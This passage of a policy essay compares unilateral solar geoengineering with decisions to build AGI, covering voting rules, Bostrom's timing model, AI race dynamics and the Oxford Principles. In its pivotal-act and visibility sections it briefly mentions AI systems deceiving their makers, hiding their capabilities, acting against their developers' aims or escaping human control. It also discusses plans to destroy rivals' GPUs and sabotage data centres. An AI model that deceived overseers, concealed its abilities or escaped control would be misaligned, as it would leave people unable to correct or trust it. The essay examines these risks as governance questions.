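It doesn't follow that poor countries all agree. Hassan and Thompson spoke to activists, young people and officials at the 2025 assembly and found a wide range of views, from support for a ban to worries about dismissing the technology too early. One person told them, "Not talking about it doesn't stop it from being decided somewhere else." (Hassan and Thompson work for DSG, which wants public deliberation about solar geoengineering, so they had a reason to notice people who wanted to learn more.)

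Supporters also appeal to precaution. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) describes an argument by the lawyer Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and others that precaution rules out a dangerous activity until there is evidence that its risks are acceptable. They say small experiments can't supply that evidence for SAI, because only full-scale use would show what it does to the climate, and by then people would already be living with the results. They conclude that nobody should develop it.

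This argument would be convincing if the alternative were safe. The campaign's own account of precaution includes weighing the harms of inaction as well as those of action. But the campaign refuses to count the danger of warming in favour of SAI, because it says the proper response to warming is to cut emissions. That reasoning holds for harm that emission cuts can still prevent, but cutting emissions won't help people whom heat will kill before the cuts take effect.

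### Is fair control impossible?

The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's strongest argument is that large-scale use "cannot be fairly and effectively governed in the current system of international institutions". Climate modelers usually assume that somebody would run stratospheric aerosol injection carefully, with global cooperation, for decades. More research on aerosols wouldn't change the fact that no existing institution could guarantee this, or that the people most exposed to the risks have the least influence.

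The failed talks support this claim, but a ban needs governance too. The same governments would have to agree to it and then uphold it, perhaps through decades of worsening heat.

The campaign cites earlier bans as models, including those on biological weapons and landmines, but neither is very reassuring. The Soviet Union joined the biological weapons treaty and secretly built up a huge weapons programme. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and two of them are the countries most likely to be able to cool the planet alone.

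Still, a ban would probably be easier to run than a cooling programme. States under a ban wouldn't have to argue every year about the right temperature, and a fleet of SAI aircraft would be much harder to hide than a laboratory. If today's institutions can't control SAI fairly, that is a good reason for a ban now but a weaker reason for a permanent one, because institutions can improve and warming can get worse.

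### Everyone who is affected

The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement quotes a resolution in which the European Parliament wanted a ban because nobody had shown that the technology was safe and because there was no "full global consensus on its acceptability". Taken literally, the second reason would require everyone to agree before anyone used SAI.

This rests on what political philosophers call the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The second Oxford Principle relies on something similar. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that the all-affected principle is circular, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, which depends on who is in the group. He concluded that the principle should include everyone who might be affected by any of the possible decisions.

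That group is absurdly large for most decisions, but it is about right for SAI, because both cooling the planet and refusing to cool it affect everybody. Goodin's version also prevents anyone from counting only the people SAI might hurt as affected.

But having a say is different from having a veto. The non-use campaign also draws this distinction, rightly arguing that consulting people and then ignoring them isn't the same as getting their consent. It cites the UN declaration on Indigenous peoples' rights, which sets out a standard of free, prior and informed consent.

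That standard makes most sense when people can refuse on their own behalf. A patient who turns down an operation doesn't stop anyone else from having one, and a village that refuses a mine on its land usually leaves other villages free to accept one. Nobody can refuse SAI just for themselves, so if everyone had to agree, one country could block a programme that protected people elsewhere, whatever its reasons. It might do so because it profits from the melting ice. In a reply to Simmens, someone who signed himself RobertC asked whether Russia, China and perhaps the United States might oppose refreezing the Arctic because they want its shipping route and minerals.

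A veto might be reasonable for places that could lose their food or water, until the programme is changed to protect them. An objector that would lose its rain could fairly reply that it isn't harming anybody, only declining to be put at risk, but that reply is much weaker from one that would lose a shipping route. Somebody other than the objector would still have to judge whether the danger was real.

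### What would people agree to?

If actual unanimity is impossible, it may be enough that people would agree if they thought about deployment fairly. John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. Someone who didn't know whether they would live in Delhi or Boston couldn't favour either city.

A person behind the veil of ignorance might accept the odds in Harding and colleagues' main model, where cooling lowers the risk of death for 65% of people and raises it for the rest. Another might refuse because of the small chance of a disastrous drought, which the model doesn't cover. Rawls thought people would choose cautiously, but it isn't obvious whether accepting or refusing is the cautious choice here.

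Imagined consent is also a weak justification because, as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s, you aren't bound by a contract that you would have signed but didn't. A lone actor could easily persuade itself that everyone would agree with its plan if they were reasonable.

Unanimity is more useful for choosing a voting rule than for choosing a global temperature. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how many votes a sensible person would want a group to require. A low threshold makes it easy for others to make decisions that harm you, while a high one makes the group waste time bargaining and fail to do things that would help you. They argued that people could unanimously agree, in advance, on a rule that lets later decisions pass without everyone's consent. When inaction is harmful, people choosing a rule this way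 should want a lower threshold than they otherwise would, because failing to decide does more damage.

### A body that can outvote objectors

In 2009 the philosopher David Morrow and the climate scientists Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer compared geoengineering research with research on patients. Scientists can't get consent from everyone on Earth, so the three proposed that governments consent on behalf of their people. They later examined what would make an international body legitimate enough to approve experiments. The philosopher Daniel Callies argued in 2018 that an institution could rightly coordinate action on geoengineering if it met conditions such as being open and accountable and doing better than the available alternatives.

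On this view, people can have good reason to accept a decision they voted against. The condition about alternatives matters here because doing nothing is an alternative. A body would fail the test if it reliably blocked useful cooling or reliably approved reckless cooling.

The Montreal Protocol is a partial precedent. Its members can vote to tighten controls on chemicals it already covers. This takes a two-thirds majority, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others, and the change then binds members who voted against it. So far members have preferred to reach agreement without voting, but they know that one country can't block a change forever. Adding a new chemical, such as sulphur dioxide, is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

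To help decide how big the majority should be, suppose twenty states all want what is best for the world, and each has a 70% chance of judging a plan correctly, independently of the others. The table shows how often a plan would go ahead under different rules.

| Who must approve | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Any one state | almost 100% | 99.9% |
| Any five states | almost 100% | 76% |
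| A majority (11) | 95% | 2% |
| Three quarters (15) | 42% | less than 0.01% |
| All twenty | 0.08% | almost never |

Requiring unanimity would block nearly every good plan, and requiring a three-quarters majority would block more than half of them. If good and bad plans are equally likely, the three-quarters rule is better than a simple majority only when carrying out a bad plan does more than about 30 times as much harm as blocking a good one.

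Real governments would do worse than this because they would make many of the same mistakes as each other. They would also want different things, and Weitzman's case for a three-quarters vote depends on that. But requiring that much agreement would also block some good plans.

The outcome also depends on whose votes count. If each of the UN's 193 members had one vote, the sixty or so countries that Gupta counts would hold 31% of the votes and could block any plan that needed three quarters. Weighting votes by population could change the result. One possible compromise, modeled on the Montreal Protocol's double majority, would require approval for SAI from a majority of all states and a majority of those in the regions most likely to lose rain.

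No body with these powers exists. Biermann and Gupta suggest taking the subject to the UN General Assembly, where the Global South has most of the votes, but its resolutions wouldn't bind the countries that can build the aircraft. The Centre for Future Generations thinks rules are unlikely to prevent unilateral action unless the major powers see those rules as in their own interest.

### A coalition of the willing

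If a proper institution is too slow, a group of willing countries could start without one. John Nissen, who also answered Simmens, argued that the Arctic is changing so fast that SAI has gone from a last resort to a first resort, and people who believe that won't want to wait for 193 governments to agree.

A coalition deals with harmful inaction better than a unanimity rule does, because nobody outside it can prolong warming by refusing to join. Its members would probably also check each other's work. But people outside the coalition still have no say.

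Another problem with a coalition of willing states is that its members select themselves by agreeing. If any five of the twenty states in the example can go ahead together, a bad plan still gets through 76% of the time. The five agreements have to be weighed against the fifteen refusals, which are also evidence about whether the plan is good. A coalition should therefore have to report how many countries it asked and how many refused.

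The coalition could earn more trust by letting any country join on equal terms and giving members likely to lose from the programme a vote on how much cooling to do. Each of these steps would make it more like the legitimate institution it was meant to replace.

### People who aren't born yet

Most of the people affected by either choice can't vote on it because they haven't been born yet. Both sides claim to speak for them. Wewerinke-Singh warns that SAI would lock future generations into depending on it, while the Centre for Future Generations warns that refusing to study SAI would leave them without the knowledge to decide.

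Appealing to future people's consent also runs into what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. A policy as large as SAI would change where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a century or so different people would have been born. Someone alive in 2150 might suffer because of our choice, but couldn't say they would have been better off under the other one, since they would never have existed. Most philosophers, including Parfit, don't conclude that we may do as we like to the future. But we can't settle the matter by asking whether future people would consent to being made worse off.

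Future generations can't vote on stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), so it is more practical to ask what each choice would leave them able to do. If we keep emitting, refusing SAI leaves them a hotter planet, and using it leaves them a programme that they can't stop suddenly. If SAI is used, the best option is to cut emissions quickly as well, so that they can wind it down. Any body that approved SAI could insist on a credible plan for ending it, which future generations would have to carry out.

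### When an agreement comes under pressure

Rules that governments adopt in calm times may not survive a crisis. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (October 2026) tests this with four scenarios set in 2036, which more than 250 policymakers, scientists, activists and members of the public helped create. The scenarios assume that emissions stay fairly close to their current path. They are meant for planning, not prediction.

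ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) summarises four scenarios. In one, an international agreement on restraint comes under strain. In another, a country accuses a rival of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and nobody can check the accusation. A third involves a company planning a large outdoor test, and the fourth involves false rumours about an Arctic research programme.

The first scenario is a hard case for a permanent ban. Suppose a country has signed one, and then tens of thousands of its people die of heat in a single summer. If the agreement has no procedure for making exceptions, the government can only obey it or break it. With a procedure, the government could ask the other members to approve a limited programme before acting alone, though they might refuse. Since governments could abuse any exception, the other members would have to decide what counts as an emergency.

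The second scenario is a problem for every standard, because it hardly matters whether an agreement needed a majority or unanimity if nobody can tell who has broken it. The Centre recommends independent monitoring, which would help countries that want to ban SAI as well as those that want to use it.

The same project ran three two-day crisis simulations, with 35 academics, activists and policy experts playing governments and other parties. None produced an agreed framework for SAI. Players representing states used the unclear line between research and deployment to protect their own experiments, and often overlooked the scientists taking part. The organisers had given everyone aims and red lines, so some deadlock was likely, and 35 people playing roles can't show what real governments would do. A ban is also a kind of framework, and the players didn't agree on one, which is a problem for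 supporters of a ban who might cite the result as proof that nobody can govern SAI.

A temporary ban that a large majority could lift would probably hold up better than a permanent one. Deadlock would no longer leave anyone free to act, and people dying of heat could ask for help through a process that no single country could block. Governments would have to agree on the voting rule before they knew who would need it. In November 2026, the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, ended without agreement on its main decision.

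## How is a decision to build AGI like acting alone on the climate, and how is it not?

Governments have discussed solar geoengineering at the UN before anyone has used it at scale. AI companies are already building more and more capable systems, and some of the people who lead them say stopping would be harmful. One argument for this is that people AI could have saved would die during a delay, and the other is that less careful people would build AGI instead.

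### Waiting costs lives

Nick Bostrom, who helped describe the unilateralist's curse, has also written the most careful version of the argument that not building advanced AI does harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and Bostrom doesn't separate it sharply from AGI. He compares building it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without the operation.

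About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. That is around 150 times as many people as 1 °C of cooling would save each year in Harding and colleagues' central estimate.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Suppose a successful launch would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, so that only about one person in 1,400 died each year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it still lengthens the average life as long as

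(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x can be as high as 97%. If AI would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33%.

Hardly anyone would accept a 97% chance of death in return for a 3% chance of living for a thousand years. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would even toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. His later models account for this caution and for the option of waiting while research makes AI safer.

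Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate afterwards, and r the rate at which research reduces the risk. In the basic version of the waiting model, it is worth waiting until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it halves each year, the best wait is about two and a half years, and the risk at launch is about 3%. If it falls by only 1% a year, it is better to launch immediately.

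The 2.5% death rate is too high for this purpose. It matches the average time people have left to live, but only about 0.75% of the world's population, or 62 million people, die each year, because most people alive now are not close to death. With 0.75% in the formula, the eight-month wait becomes about 11 years, though the true figure would be somewhat lower because today's population will die faster as it ages. The basic model therefore makes short delays look about three times as deadly as they are.

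In his more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that safety research will speed up once researchers have a real AGI to study. Under this assumption, the best plan is often to develop AGI quickly, then pause for a few months or years before fully releasing it. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom doesn't conclude that anyone may launch AGI alone, and he says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The analysis counts only people who are already alive, and he said in a discussion of the paper on LessWrong that he wouldn't endorse that assumption all things considered. If future generations count too, extinction is a far greater loss, and a few more years of safety research are easier to justify.

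The comparison with surgery also leaves out who decides. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but launching AGI would affect all eight billion people, including those who would rather wait. Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ. The old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, while young and comfortable people have less to lose by waiting for a safer one.

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom's paper has "not a word about consent". He thinks requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which even he finds excessive, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's people to agree first. He also worries that the paper will encourage AI executives. It has reached one of them, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, Clark (2026) summarised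 the paper's message as "we should go for it", though he also reported Bostrom's view that a late pause might make sense.

Bostrom's argument supports the weak conclusion of the argument from harmful inaction, which is that a lack of consent can't by itself rule out building AGI. It doesn't support the strong conclusion that anyone able to build AGI may do so without asking.

### If we don't build it, someone worse will

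Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues instead that stopping AI or even slowing it much is "fundamentally untenable". In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.

Anthropic similarly argues in its safety policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this was the company's main justification for rewriting the policy in February 2026.

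This argument is clearly right in part, because a lab that closed tomorrow wouldn't save anyone from a risk that its rivals were still creating. But every lab can make the same argument about the others, and each lab that keeps going for this reason gives the others another reason to keep going. The argument also supports what these companies would want to do anyway. Amodei himself writes that AI could bring in "literally trillions of dollars per year", and that this makes even simple restraints hard to pass.

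Even if its premises are true, the argument could justify staying close to the front of the race, but a company already ahead needs another reason to go faster. Bostrom points out that a leading developer could "burn" some of its lead by spending the time on extra precautions. Such a pause needs no treaty, and it ends when a competitor catches up. He also says that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months.

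Amodei wants to lengthen democracies' lead by denying authoritarian countries advanced chips and the machines that make them. This might slow those countries down for a few years, and democracies could use that time to build AI more carefully. So he doesn't think speed is good in itself, but his plan requires the rest of the world to trust a small group of countries and companies to use the time well.

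### Pivotal acts

Some people in AI safety have suggested that the first group to build safe AGI should use it to stop everyone else. They call this a pivotal act, meaning a single step that changes the world enough to end the danger. Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, sets out the argument before rejecting it:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its builders align it very carefully with human values.
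2. If the first group builds a safe AGI but lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI.
3. So the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

Yudkowsky's example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that most advanced AI runs on. In a passage that Critch quotes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky argues that nothing gentler would work, because an AI weak enough to be harmless would also be too weak to stop other developers from destroying the world a year later.

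The closest climate equivalent would be one country destroying everyone else's coal plants. Unlike cooling the planet, this would be a direct attack on other people's property.

Critch accepts the first step of the argument. He nearly accepts the second, but he would change "if the group lets them continue" to "if the world lets other projects continue". The change matters because if governments can shut down dangerous projects, a lab doesn't have to. He expects labs to develop surprising abilities before they reach AGI. They could show these to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology.

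He also thinks that merely planning a pivotal act does harm. Competitors who learn of the plan will race harder and may fear for their physical safety. The lab will have to hire people willing to attack other companies, and these people may not trust each other. Once the lab has a powerful system, it will feel pressure to use the system before anyone can intervene. And the AGI it sends to destroy the other projects might be deceiving its makers.

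Critch thinks humanity should have some way to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to build it. He imagines many states and companies each setting up part of a network that could disable dangerous computers with electromagnetic pulses. He calls this a pivotal process and thinks it would be safer because it could happen gradually.

Yudkowsky objected in a comment on the post *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, asking who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had written "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such measures are, and that a vague proposal only sounds less scary. Someone replying to Critch's earlier post similarly complained that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan."

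The disagreement is mostly about whether evidence can get governments to act in time. Critch's prediction has been fairly accurate so far. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says that many policymakers have become more open to acting since Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released to selected organisations in 2026, showed what AI could do to computer security. But he also fears that government action is at least a year behind the technology. This response is better than Yudkowsky expected, though perhaps not enough to satisfy him.

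Another problem with leaving a pivotal act to a single lab is that the lab would have to be right both that its own AGI was safe and that the other projects were too dangerous to continue. Several labs could believe this about themselves at the same time, and the most confident would act first. This is the unilateralist's curse again, but a mistaken lab could do far more damage than a landowner who releases a few rabbits.

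### The two cases side by side

Few people have compared AGI with solar geoengineering in any detail. Stuart Armstrong mentioned both in his reply to the paper on the unilateralist's curse. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists many other models that scholars have proposed for governing AI, including civil aviation, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the physics laboratory CERN and arms control, but not geoengineering. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares AI with climate change and finds that AI moves faster, involves more varied actors and creates more immediate competition. A comparison with solar geoengineering therefore has to draw mainly on two separate literatures.

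| Feature | SAI | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $3.5 billion to start slowly, and tens of billions a year for a large programme | Hundreds of billions a year across the industry, but the cost of a given ability falls quickly |
| Who could do it | Ten countries could build the aircraft, and perhaps two could resist pressure to stop | A few leading companies, with others not far behind |
| Private gain | Modest, since everyone shares the cooling | Possibly trillions of dollars a year, and military power |
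| Can others see it? | Yes, almost certainly | They can see the data centres but not the work inside |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Yes, but a sudden stop could be disastrous after years of use | Companies can switch off their own models but can't recall ones that people have downloaded |
| How well do we know the harm of inaction? | The warming is well understood, but the lives SAI would save are uncertain | The deaths are well counted, but the share AI could prevent is a guess |
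| Who causes that harm? | Mainly the countries that emit the most | Nobody causes ageing, but AI developers help to cause the race |
| Can others resist? | Yes, over several years | Perhaps, but they might have only months |

**Cost and the number of actors.** SAI is cheap for a state and will probably stay at about the same price, because aircraft don't get much cheaper from year to year. The cost of getting a given level of performance from AI, however, has been falling fast. Building the most advanced model is still expensive, but many more actors may be able to afford next year what only a few companies can afford this year.

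Many of these others don't have to build their own models, because some developers release their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for anyone to download and run. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that released models spread cheaply, whereas nuclear fission takes rare materials and complex infrastructure. Horton and colleagues could count the countries able to build the right aircraft, but a similar count for AI would soon be out of date.

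**Private gain.** A country that cools the planet can't keep the cooling for itself. Companies can sell the equipment, but even Stardust's old projection for full-scale deployment was only about $1.5 billion a year. Amodei thinks AI and chip companies might earn around $3 trillion a year between them, about 2,000 times as much. Whoever has the best AI can also refuse to share it, which gives governments a military reason to want it first. So it should be much harder to talk an AI developer out of going ahead.

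**Visibility.** Nobody could hide a fleet of SAI aircraft. Large data centres are also hard to hide, but outsiders can't easily tell whether one is answering customers' questions or training a dangerous new model. According to Haggstrom, Amodei told an interviewer that if anyone had an AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", we would know. Haggstrom is less sure, pointing to growing evidence that AI systems can recognise their own situation, which a badly aligned one might use to hide its capabilities.

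**Reversibility.** A government could stop SAI fairly safely in the first few years, but stopping gets more dangerous as the programme masks more warming. Some researchers have argued that fairly simple policies could prevent a termination shock, but the political theorist Catriona McKinnon finds their assumptions about lasting trust and cooperation "heroically optimistic". *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* concludes that SAI would need almost perfect governance for decades to avoid the worst risks.

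AI has what *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* calls "one-way doors", such as AI agents that act against their makers' aims. A company that finds a fault in time can switch off a model on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that people have already copied. If a system escaped human control completely, there might be no second chance. SAI continues only while people keep flying the planes, so they can change their minds every year, whereas a single release of an AI model could do lasting harm.

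The difference is smaller if AGI arrives gradually. Bostrom accepts that it may come through a long series of improvements and releases rather than in a single launch. People could then stop between steps, as they could with a slow SAI programme, but they might not know which step was dangerous.

We know fairly well how many people die each day and what they die of, but it is much less certain how many of those deaths AI could prevent, and how soon. Nobody has records of how superintelligence affects life expectancy. Harding and colleagues did have records of how temperature affects death rates, and even they were far from sure that cooling would save lives on balance.

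Amodei says a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through American or European regulation. Delay still does harm, because if the research starts a year later, the cure probably arrives a year later too. But approving good drugs faster could also save lives, and so could AI built only for medical research. Bostrom agrees that it could be worth waiting much longer for AGI if effective anti-ageing treatments came first. As with SAI, there are alternatives to AGI other than doing nothing.

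**Who causes the harm.** A big emitter that refuses to use SAI is still heating the planet, whereas an AI company that holds back isn't causing anyone to age. If doing harm is worse than allowing it, as most people think, that counts more heavily against a risky launch of AGI than against SAI by a country that caused much of the warming.

The companies can't say the same about the danger from careless rivals, because they helped to create it. Their rivals learn from each new model what is possible, and each model attracts more money to the field. Gardiner's reply to the "arm the future" argument applies here. He argues that people who can see they are heading towards a terrible choice should first try to stop making that choice necessary.

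### Could rivals stop each other?

In 2025 three Americans proposed that states should deter each other from trying to dominate the world with AI. They were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction (Hendrycks et al., 2025). If one state made an aggressive bid to get superintelligence first, its rivals would sabotage the project, with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The three think the AI superpowers are already in this position, because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

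The plan is almost the reverse of a pivotal act, because everyone else stops the leader. It partly meets Critch's objection, since states rather than AI companies would hold the power to destroy hardware. But rival states protecting their own positions would still fall far short of the shared process he wants.

Counter-geoengineering means undoing someone else's cooling. *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (Parker, 2018) finds that any state that could credibly threaten to do this would, in effect, have a veto over solar geoengineering. Hendrycks and his co-authors want a similar veto over AI.

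A veto over AI would be harder to use well. If a country starts SAI, its opponents have years to watch the aircraft, complain and impose sanctions before the cooling becomes large. Sabotage has to come before a rival's AI is powerful enough to defend itself, so a government might have to attack on a guess about what is happening inside a building. It could start a needless war by attacking too early, but it may lose its chance if it waits too long.

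It is also hard to say what counts as an aggressive bid for dominance, because every leading developer is trying to build a better model than its rivals have. A state could improve its AI a little each month, like a slow SAI programme, without ever giving others a clear reason to attack.

The threat of sabotage could also make matters worse. In Heyen and colleagues' model, a country that expects others to undo part of its cooling responds by cooling more. A state building AGI that feared sabotage might hide its data centres, spread them out or hurry to finish before an attack. Hiding them would make the deterrent less reliable, because rivals would find it even harder to know when to act.

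Even perfect deterrence would stop only one kind of danger. Two superpowers that kept pace with each other might never provoke an attack, yet both could still build something unsafe. Sabotage can't stop a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Other countries would share the risk but have little say, as with Horton and colleagues' two superpowers. An agreement would be much better than deterrence, though deterrence might give countries time to reach one.

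### A free driver, a race, or both?

Martin and Moore point out in a Harvard law journal that solar geoengineering attracts free drivers because it is cheap and faces few legal constraints. Being the first to build AGI is expensive, but the possible gain is so large that the cost may not deter anyone who can raise the money. Once someone releases a dangerous system, everyone else has to live with it too.

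If several developers are able to launch AGI, the least worried one could therefore set the date for everyone. In Bostrom's basic model, with his own figures and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, a developer who thinks the risk starts at 5% would launch at once. One who thinks it starts at 20% would wait eight months, and one who thinks it starts at 50% would wait more than nine years.

The most eager developer may be right about the risk. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that selfish actors who want to survive should be willing to take riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. So better safety research might not always help, because it could tempt some of them to launch sooner.

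AGI differs from SAI in how other actors respond. Other countries have less reason to add cooling of their own when one country cools the planet, but a company that gets closer to AGI gives its competitors more reason to hurry. A free driver at least gets the outcome it wants, while everyone in a race may launch earlier than they would like.

Suppose two companies think launching AGI now has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that waiting two years would cut this to 5%. If each expects the other to wait, it may prefer to wait too, because being first isn't worth making a catastrophe 15 percentage points more likely. But if each expects the other to launch now, it will face the 20% risk anyway and waiting would only lose it the chance to be first, so both might launch even though both would prefer that neither did.

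An agreement that both companies could verify would solve this problem, because neither would then want to break it. It wouldn't work on a third company that thinks the risk is only 1%, or that cares more about being first than about the danger, so that company would have to be compelled to comply.

AGI is probably both a race and a free driver problem. Amodei and Anthropic describe a race when they say they would be more careful if they could trust others to slow down. But if the leading companies did slow down together, the least worried of the remaining developers would set the pace, and they might catch up quickly by building on models that anyone can download. The race looks like the more urgent problem today because the leading companies are closest to AGI.

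Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is racing reluctantly or wants AGI as soon as possible, since either kind of company would build as fast as it could and blame its competitors. A better test is whether the company supports limits that would bind it along with everyone else. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asks for a law that would let the American government block dangerous models, including Anthropic's. That is some evidence that he means what he says about the race, though such a law would do little to slow a developer in China.

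## Which of these rules can be applied to AGI decisions?

Work on rules for solar geoengineering could start early because nobody had built the aircraft needed to do it. Anyone who adapts those rules to AGI has to account for companies that are already trying to build it and have investors and products to protect.

### Companies already own the technology

The first Oxford Principle is that public bodies should regulate geoengineering in the public interest. For AGI, this would mean that governments decide how much risk its builders may impose on everyone else, and make sure the benefits reach people other than shareholders.

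Rayner and colleagues also wanted a presumption against exclusive control by any company, but it comes too late for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's IPO prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A government would have to pay an enormous amount to buy these companies out.

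Giving everyone the technology isn't a good answer for AGI either. If Stardust had to share its patents, more countries could make the particles, but they would still need a fleet of aircraft to spread them. A country that had the weights of a leading AI model would need only enough chips to run it.

The closest thing to this norm inside the companies is their legal form. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against the shareholders' profits. But Delaware, where American companies often register, lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue to enforce that duty, which excludes the labourer in Delhi.

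Medicines are a better model. Private companies own and profit heavily from them, but a public regulator decides whether they can go on sale. The first principle can work for AGI in the same way if governments decide what is permitted and leave ownership as it is. No government has yet taken that power over the most advanced AI models.

### What would public buy-in look like?

Under the second Oxford Principle, researchers should consult the people their work affects. AGI would affect everyone, so the equivalent is some form of worldwide public agreement before anyone builds it.

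The best-known demand for this is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Well over 100,000 people have signed it.

Requiring both conditions makes sense, because scientists can judge whether a safety method works but have no special authority over how much risk other people should accept. But the statement doesn't define "broad" or "strong". If "broad" meant that 90% of the relevant scientists agreed, just over 10% of them could keep the ban in place indefinitely. The statement also requires public support for lifting the ban but none for keeping it, although some people would die waiting. The Oxford Principles have the same gap.

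Polls are the cheapest way to measure buy-in. In a poll that the institute published with the statement, 64% of American adults wanted developers to hold off on superhuman AI until someone had proved it safe and controllable, or never to build it. Only about 5% supported fast development with little regulation. The result is clear, but the poll covered only one country, respondents may have thought about the question for less than a minute, and the organisation that published it wants a ban.

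A citizens' assembly gives people more time. Organisers choose members by lottery to roughly resemble the population, and the members hear evidence from several sides before they make recommendations. In Ireland, 99 citizens spent five weekends on the law against abortion and recommended changing it. In a 2018 referendum, 66% of voters then chose to remove the constitutional ban.

Ireland had a parliament that could call the referendum and a public that accepted the result, but the world has neither. In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people, chosen by lottery from around the world, discussed the climate crisis, but no government had to act on its recommendations. An assembly that small is also an imprecise measure of opinion. If 60% of humanity supported a plan, chance alone could produce an assembly with 50% or 70% in favour.

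An assembly couldn't meet before every training run, so it would be more useful to ask people in advance what level of risk they would accept, and in return for what. Specialists would then judge whether a particular model was within the limit. People in Delhi and Boston might give different answers, which is a reason to ask both.

AI companies say they want outside input on safety. Newsday quotes OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, as saying that democratic institutions should develop safety frameworks with "broad stakeholder input". So far, the public has mostly taken part by answering polls.

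### Publishing the risks instead of the methods

Geoengineers can publish nearly everything, because a paper about droplets is of little use without aircraft to spray them. A paper about how to train a more powerful model could give a well-funded rival most of what it needs. Publishing the full details of a model's hacking test might also teach someone to hack.

So the AGI version of the third principle has to separate what a model can do from how its builders made it. A developer could publish:

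- what the model can do in dangerous areas, at a level of detail that doesn't help attackers
- incidents in which it did something its developers hadn't intended
- the conditions under which the company would stop training or withdraw the model
- who decided to go ahead, and who objected.

The more sensitive material, such as the exact tests and the weaknesses they found, could go to reviewers who have agreed to keep it secret. This is less disclosure than the Oxford Principles call for, and outsiders would have to trust the reviewers. But people could still compare what a company promised with what it did.

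Some of this already happens. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models with parts blacked out. Securities law also forces some disclosure, though a prospectus is meant to protect people who might buy shares. Basu notes that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". People who never buy shares are exposed to the same risks.

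The American government has been less open about its own part. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary process for giving officials early access to new models. That September, a group of advocacy organisations asked him to release the framework for these reviews and objected to running the process confidentially (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They have a good case, because explaining how officials review a model doesn't tell anyone how to build one.

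Announcing what a new model can do may make rivals hurry, even if the announcement is carefully edited to leave out details. Publishing a few months late would help. But companies should report serious incidents without delay, because others may be about to make the same mistake.

### Who pays the auditor?

The fourth principle calls for assessment by people independent of the researchers. AI now has something similar on paper. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

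1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems.
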